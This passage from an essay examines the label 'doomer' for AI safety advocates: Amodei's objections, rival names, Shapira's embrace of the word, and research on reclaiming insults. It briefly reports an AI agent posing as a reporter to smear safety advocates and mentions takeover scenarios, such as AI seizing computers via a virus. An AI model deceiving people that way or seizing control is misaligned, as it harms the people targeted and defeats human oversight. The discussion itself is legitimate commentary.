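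The main objection to d/acc came from AI safety advocates. As Buterin summarised it, building defences would be a fine plan with fifty years to spare, but general AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, so governments would have to slow the dangerous technologies as well as speed up the helpful ones. He took this seriously and discussed which regulations he could accept, including legal liability for people who use AI to do harm. He also noticed that some people called themselves d/acc while paying little attention to defence.

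"D/acc" can't replace "doomer" because it names a programme and would not describe Yudkowsky, who wants a halt. It may also have the fault that Ruby found in "doomer". Nielsen observed that all the visions of technology that survive have good labels and that they tend to attract tribes, and added that "tribe is often the enemy of good thought".

### Dario Amodei's objection

In an interview released on 30 July 2025, Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer. Kantrowitz's profile in Big Technology (2025) explains his anger. Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long illness, and within about four years a medical breakthrough had raised the cure rate for that illness from 50% to about 95%. Amodei switched from physics to biology around the time of the death. He later moved to AI because he thought the problems of biology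 were too complex for human researchers to solve alone.

He therefore felt he understood the harm of delay better than his accusers did. In the transcript published by Singju Post (2025), he said that some people who cheer for acceleration on Twitter have no "humanistic sense of the benefit of the technology" and that they "completely lack any moral credibility" when they call him a doomer. He pointed to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes how AI could improve billions of lives.

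This convincingly answers the charge that he dislikes technology, but it doesn't address his forecast. Two months later, he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

His objection deals only partly with his policy. The remark that angered him was "This guy's a doomer, he wants to slow things down", and he answered that he warned about the risks so that nobody would have to slow down. But later in the interview he said that if AI models got a few years ahead while the methods for controlling them stayed where they were, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot". By September 2026 he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The remark would then have described what he wanted more accurately, although it would still have been wrong to infer that he didn't care about cures.

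Amodei rejected the label "doomer" for himself but used it for others. "People call me a doomer. I'm not, but there are doomers out there," he told Kantrowitz. He meant people who say they know that nobody can build powerful AI safely, and he called their arguments "gobbledygook". It is unclear how many people fit that description, since even Yudkowsky's estimate leaves some room for success.

Six months later, Amodei widened the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, dates to 26 January 2026. Amodei told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, much as the climate scientist Michael Mann had said of climate doomers.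 His comparison to religion is closer to Andreessen, who had compared worry about AI to a cult in 2023.

Safety advocates now had reason to object to Amodei's own use of "doomerism". The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused him of trying to look like a sensible middle ground by "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". Zvi thought Amodei's essay blamed two unequal sides equally and criticized the wrong one more harshly. Amodei had a legitimate point about fatalism, but "doomerism" was a poor word for it. He knew how loosely people used the word because they had applied it to him, and readers who had heard it used for anyone worried about AI could think he was criticizing all of them.

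### Names for the other side

Safety advocates have also looked for a name for people who dismiss the risk. One commenter on Ruby's post expected critics to shrug and say that safety advocates had started the name-calling with "AI Risk Deniers". In another LessWrong discussion, members looked for a name that was as short and catchy as "doomer" and implied the same amount of respect, suggesting "Foomers", "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders" and "AI maniacs", among others. One member liked "Doers", which the economist Tyler Cowen had used in an email, because it was clear and not offensive. Another suggested "Mary Sues", after the implausibly perfect heroines of amateur fiction, arguing that these people were engaged in wishful thinking.

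The most serious argument was about the label "deniers". Its defender thought a neutral observer who heard "doomers versus deniers" wouldn't find "deniers" harsher than "doomers". An opponent replied that "denier" was forceful because of its association with climate change, where trillions of measurements support the scientists, and roughly estimated the evidence on AI risk at about a hundred data points. The defender answered that nobody was claiming certain doom, and that it was unreasonable to reject even the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

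Another objection was that people called climate deniers dispute whether climate change is happening, whereas many AI optimists agree that powerful AI is coming and welcome it. The comparison still partly holds, since some opponents of climate policy argue that more carbon dioxide is good for plants.

All four of Ruby's reasons apply to "denier". It turns a view into an identity, outsiders chose it, it is plainly an insult, and it has no fixed meaning. It could refer to Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is tiny, to someone who expects AI progress to stall, or to Marcus, who rejects one extinction scenario while warning about other harms. It fits best when someone says there is no danger at all, as Trump did when he called the warnings a hoax. For everyone else, it also implies that the facts are settled, though AI researchers still disagree about the risk.

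Safety advocates also have less excuse for using an insult than their critics did in 2023, because many of their opponents chose the names "e/acc" and "accelerationist" for themselves. Those names don't cover Marcus or LeCun, but they are accurate and polite for the people who chose them.

### How the names compare

The judgements in this table are rough, particularly those about acceptance, which nobody has surveyed.

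| Name | Accuracy | Brevity | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Fits Ben, misdescribes Anna | Very short | Common among critics; many of its targets dislike it |
| AI safety advocate | Good, though "safety" has several meanings | Longer, but familiar | Widely used by reporters and by many advocates |
| AI pessimist | Also fits critics of doom talk, such as Marcus | Short | Little sign of use as a replacement |
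| AI concerned | True of Anna, but also of much of the public | Short, but not a noun | Little sign of use |
| AI notkilleveryoneism | Clear about the aim; misleading for those who expect survivors | Long | A few safety advocates, often as a joke |
| AGI-wary, AGI-alarmed, AGI-grim | Precise about the forecast | Short, but needs explaining | Little sign of use |
| d/acc | Fits people who want to build defences, not those who want a halt | Very short | Some people in both camps |
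| AI risk denier | Fits only those who see no risk | Short | Some safety advocates; its targets resent it |

"AI safety advocate" is the best of the names overall. Its main weakness is that it describes people's work rather than how worried they are, so it can't replace "doomer" when a speaker wants to talk about their forecast. A number or a short description does that better than any of the names.

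Neither fits easily in a headline. In October 2026, more than three years after Ruby's post, Quillette published an interview by Lehmann (2026) titled *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. "People Who Expect AI to Kill Everyone Are Wrong" would have identified more precisely whom Kaplan disagreed with, but it uses nine words where "AI Doomers Are Wrong" uses four.

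## Taking up the labels or ignoring them

Some AI safety advocates call themselves doomers. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who hosts the YouTube show and podcast *Doom Debates*, does so most openly. Many others neither adopt the word nor spend much time arguing about it.

### Liron Shapira and "Doom Debates"

In December 2023, before he had a show, Shapira told The Free Press that AI "is going to kill us". He was 36 and giving thousands of dollars a year to AI safety work. He thought AI would probably start by using a virus to take control of every computer on the planet. But he thought guessing the method missed the point, because an AI much smarter than people would beat them whatever its goal was.

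Liron Shapira started the show Doom Debates in mid-2024. Guests from all sides argue about whether AI will doom humanity. A year and a half after it started, Shapira told an audience that the show had one full-time team member besides himself. In a 2025 Doom Debates interview, *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, he called himself "a longtime AI doomer" and said he had been worried since he began reading Yudkowsky in 2007.

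Shapira means the word seriously, although he jokes about it. He introduces the podcast with "It's time to talk about the end of the world", and a jingle plays when he asks guests for their p(doom). In July 2025, in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*, he remarked that fearmongering "gets a bad rap". In February 2026, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, he said his p(doom) was about 50% and "creeping up". That is below the 80% that Ruby had assumed the word required. By "doom" he means more than extinction. He asked his guest how likely it was that, a couple of decades from now, the future would hold less value than the past did.

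Shapira wants to make the public aware of the danger and thinks "doomer" will be a "workable" label for doing so. He says that when he asks people with no technical background whether AI might go rogue and kill everybody, about three-quarters of them nod along. At the launch of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he interviewed people in the street, and some said on camera that they expected AI to kill everyone. He concluded that ordinary listeners don't assume a doomer is crazy.

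This is weak evidence, since strangers often agree with an interviewer to be polite. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes a different reaction. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx in autumn 2026, the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why activists worried about extinction had so little to do with people protesting against data centres. Both accounts may be accurate, since someone can agree that AI might kill everyone and still find it odd to campaign about it. Shapira admits that the people who agree don't lose sleep over AI and see the danger as a drama that isn't real to them.

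Shapira accepts "doomer" as a fair description of his forecast and hopes listeners will find the forecast reasonable. This differs somewhat from how Quakers reclaimed their name, because he doesn't ask listeners to hear the word as a compliment or forget what it meant.

Using a group's name also means answering for the group. Shapira is "always deeply offended" when people call doomers religious, though he grants that some are. He complained that Amodei, who had accused doomers of thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", never said which doomers he meant and so implicated all of them. In April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman's property, an engineer named John Alioto came on Shapira's show, *Doom Debates!*, to argue that Yudkowsky's violent rhetoric had helped cause it. In his notes to the episode, Shapira explained why AI doomers are not calling for violence, and referred to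 them as "we". Safety advocates who avoid the word faced the same accusation that month, but they could answer it without having to defend doomers as a group.

### Other people who chose a rude name

The programmer Borretti explained in *The Education of a Doomer* (8 September 2026) how he went from AI optimist to AI doomer. He had expected alignment to be a normal engineering problem that people would solve by experiment. He changed his mind as companies relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. He thinks this training has made models more capable but harder to understand, and more likely to pursue aims that nobody intended.

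Much of the doom he describes involves no violence. He used to assume that people would want to stay in control of AI, but now expects them to hand control over. In the weaker version of this argument, companies and countries that give AI more power outcompete those that don't. In the stronger version, AI becomes so wise and pleasant that people correctly decide it would run things better than they do. He also fears that governments will have little reason to support people once nobody needs their labor. Anyone who takes "doomer" to mean someone who expects extinction would miss most of these views.

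Borretti uses "doomer" for a conclusion he has only recently reached, not as the fixed identity that Ruby had warned about. In each part of the essay he gives his old view, his reasons for it and what changed his mind. In *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, Ruby had accepted that the word might stop being pejorative and become a convenient short label, but still wanted people to hold such views more lightly.

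Some critics of AI's present harms have adopted a different insult, "hater". In *I Am An AI Hater*, Moser (2025) objects that polite critics of AI have to begin with disclaimers, such as that they aren't entirely against it. Moser refuses to do this and calls being a hater "a kind of integrity". The essay's complaints include biased output, copyright, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

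"Hater" is easier to adopt than "doomer" because it describes only an attitude. It doesn't commit Moser to a prediction that could be proved wrong.

### Has anyone adopted "decel"?

No safety advocate seems to have adopted "decel" as Shapira adopted "doomer". Somebody may well have put it in a Twitter profile as a joke, but no programme, organisation or well-known essay uses it as a self-description. The 404 Media headline about a "decel president" turned the insult against the accelerationists' side rather than accepting it.

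An obvious reason for a man to call himself a doomer but not a decel is that "decel" sounds like "incel" and invites jokes about his love life, whereas "doomer" implies only a gloomy forecast. But the resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because people call themselves other "-cel" words, such as "napcel", for fun.

A better explanation is that people who want a slowdown already have short names for their position. They can say they support a pause, or join a group called PauseAI. Someone with a high p(doom) has no equally short alternative to "doomer", and safety advocates were already using "doom" in "p(doom)". "Decel" is also little known outside technology circles, so a campaigner who adopted it would have to explain the insult before making it less hurtful.

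Accelerationists call the effective altruism (EA) and AI safety communities "decels", and some supporters of a slowdown use the longer word "decelerate" themselves. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* urges both communities to help AI development "slow down, as fast as is safe and practical". It objects that they had not made a pause a top priority and that its author had heard surprisingly little about the idea.

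### Institutes and campaigners

Safety organisations usually describe themselves by their subject or by what they want. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are named for fields of work, and the Future of Life Institute for what it hopes to protect. PauseAI and Stop AI are named for their demands. When PauseAI accused an AI agent posing as a reporter of smearing people on its side, it called them "safety advocates".

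Their messages can still sound like a doomer's. Wennerberg quotes Stop AI posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is almost as blunt, but the "if" implies that people can still prevent the outcome. A passer-by who saw only the poster could reasonably take the protesters for fatalists, although fatalists would have little reason to protest.

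Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at MIRI, said in February 2026 that he is "not a fan" of "doomer" and tries not to amplify it. He was speaking for himself, as the guest on Shapira's episode about Amodei. He doesn't fight the word because he sympathises with journalists who need a quick way to refer to a group that most readers know little about, and because he thinks resisting it is "kind of a hopeless battle". Shapira said on the same episode that Yudkowsky, Stewart's colleague, hates the term and regards it as a weapon.

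The two men discussed the label for about two minutes in an episode of more than seventy. They spent more than twice as long on Amodei's suggestions that doomers think catastrophe is inevitable and that saying so helps to bring it about. Stewart did not object to the label, but he disputed what people infer from it. Though he put his p(doom) at 75%, he said that if he thought doom was inevitable he "would just be relaxing".

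Researchers inside the companies often give a probability of disaster without labeling themselves. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from living normally because they were dead, enslaved, or affected by wars and other collateral damage.

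A p(doom) estimate is more precise than "doomer", but listeners can misunderstand it too. Axios observed that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Wennerberg thought Hubinger had reported his estimate like "a fun little factoid", and that Shlegeris had buried his under dry qualifications.

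### The "undeterred" doomers

In late 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published *The AI doomers feel undeterred*, based on interviews with 20 people who study AI safety and governance or campaign on them. The article calls these people doomers throughout, though it notes that many would be more likely to call themselves advocates for AI safety. Its author also posted the opening in the newsletter Obsolete.

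OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and investors were talking about an AI bubble. David Sacks had said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". The article asked whether the doomers now felt chastened.

The people quoted in the opening defended their case without addressing the label. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said the argument "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, formerly of OpenAI's board, said that even if AGI took as long as 30 years, many people should be working on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that people who are hard to dismiss, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, now thought AI could be very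 dangerous.

Most of the interviewees had lengthened their timelines slightly, and some were relieved. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. His remark makes sense for someone who wants to prevent a disaster and has just learned that it may come later, but it doesn't fit the popular image of a doomer as someone embarrassed when a prediction of doom fails. For some of them, the relief was brief. By November 2026, according to Wennerberg, the AI Futures Project, which publishes *AI 2027*, expected an AI that could match a laboratory's human researchers to arrive sometime in 2027.

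These interviewees could ignore the label, but they had to answer the accusation that came with it, that their predictions had failed. Russell had to explain that his argument had never depended on a particular date.

### Experiments on reclaiming insults

Psychologists have tested whether adopting an insult weakens it. The main work is *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky, Wang and colleagues, 2013), which reports ten experiments. It proposes that an insult gives power to those who use it against others, and that people who apply it to themselves take some of that power away. *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes this as an attempt to "capture" the label and deny it to others.

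Galinsky and colleagues found that people were more willing to call themselves by a derogatory name when their group had power, but individual power made no such difference. People felt more powerful after doing so, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. The word also came to seem less negative. The effects appeared only with derogatory words, such as "queer" and "bitch", and not with descriptive ones such as "woman".

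The samples were small. Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2024), in *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*, report that two of the ten experiments had an average of 73.5 participants, split between two conditions. The effects they list range from 0.52 to 0.65 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium-sized. With about 37 people in each condition, an estimate of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.98, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

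Bianchi and colleagues repeated those two experiments with gay men. Participants listed insults for gay men, recalled an occasion when someone had used one, and rated from 1 to 7 how negative the word had felt and how powerful they had felt. The 158 men in the first study each recalled one kind of occasion, while the 99 men in the second recalled all three.

| Who applied the insult to the participant | Negativity, study 1 | Negativity, study 2 | Power, study 1 | Power, study 2 |
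|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant himself | 4.33 | 3.58 | 5.19 | 5.55 |
| Another gay man | 3.93 | 4.04 | 4.24 | 4.25 |
| A heterosexual man | 6.25 | 6.30 | 2.92 | 2.46 |

The differences between the first row and the last are large and agree with the original finding, but the participants were comparing very different memories. In the second study, 90 of the 99 memories involving a heterosexual man described open insult or discrimination, while 38 of the memories of using the word for oneself described a joke. Being among friends may explain part of the difference. The second study also included only men who had already called themselves by such a word, because the researchers turned away 235 other volunteers who lacked at least one of the three experiences.

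FORRT's *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2013 paper and lists no failed ones. A single replication of only part of the original work provides limited support for its findings.

One later experiment, not a direct replication, pointed the other way. Klysing, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels*, had 276 people read about a woman or man who used a descriptive, reclaimed or derogatory word for themselves. Participants did not see speakers who used derogatory words as more powerful, and they saw gay men who did so as having less agency, roughly the ability to act and get things done. The choice of word did not affect how powerful lesbian women seemed.

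Reclaiming an insult can also harm how others see the speaker. Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026) reports seven studies by Gloria Cheng, Jennifer Whitson and Cynthia Wang. Whitson and Wang also worked on the 2013 paper. The studies compared people who said "I am X" with people who said "I am not X". Observers found the word less negative after someone had claimed it, but they liked the speaker less and were less willing to hire or promote them. In one study, participants chatted online with a woman whose blog title either reclaimed or rejected an anti-Asian slur. Those who saw the reclaiming title were less likely to want her to lead a joint task. The backlash came mainly from people who believed most strongly that existing social hierarchies are fair.

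Listeners also need to recognise that the speaker is trying to reclaim the label. In *Taming Uncivil Discourse*, Gibson, Epstein and Magarian (2020) surveyed a national sample of Americans and an additional sample of East Asian Americans about The Slants, an Asian-American rock band that took its name from a slur. They varied whether respondents saw an all-Asian band or one with no Asian members. People who thought the band was trying to reclaim the word judged it less insulting.

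### How far the results apply to "doomer"

The slurs in these studies target people for their sex, sexuality or ethnicity. AI safety advocates are a small group with rich donors, and critics call them doomers for what they believe. Unlike a gay man who calls himself queer, Shapira also makes a claim about the future when he calls himself a doomer. Listeners may reject that claim however friendly the word has become.

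It also isn't clear that "doomer" is derogatory enough for the effects to appear. On Twitter it is mostly an insult, but Oliver Habryka reported people in Berkeley offices using it as a plain description. Someone who has never heard it used with contempt will hear "I'm a doomer" only as a forecast, and Gibson and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect any benefit when the listener sees nothing to reclaim.

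Safety advocates had more public attention after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 than ever before. If the finding about group power applies to them, more of them should begin to call themselves doomers. Borretti's essay doesn't count as an early case, because he published it on the day Coxon resigned. The best-funded institutes still avoid the word, so money alone has not had this effect.

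Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that individual advocates' interests conflict with the group's. Amodei says "I'm not" a doomer, which probably protects his own reputation but leaves the word just as harsh for everyone else. Shapira may make it milder for the others but be less liked for it. That is a serious problem for a campaigner, because people have to trust him before they will consider his forecast.

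None of these studies measured whether listeners found a speaker's argument more convincing. To find out, researchers could play three groups the same short talk about AI risk, changing only whether the speaker calls himself a doomer, denies being one, or doesn't mention the word. They could then ask listeners how much they trusted him, how insulting "doomer" seemed, and how likely they now thought a catastrophe was.
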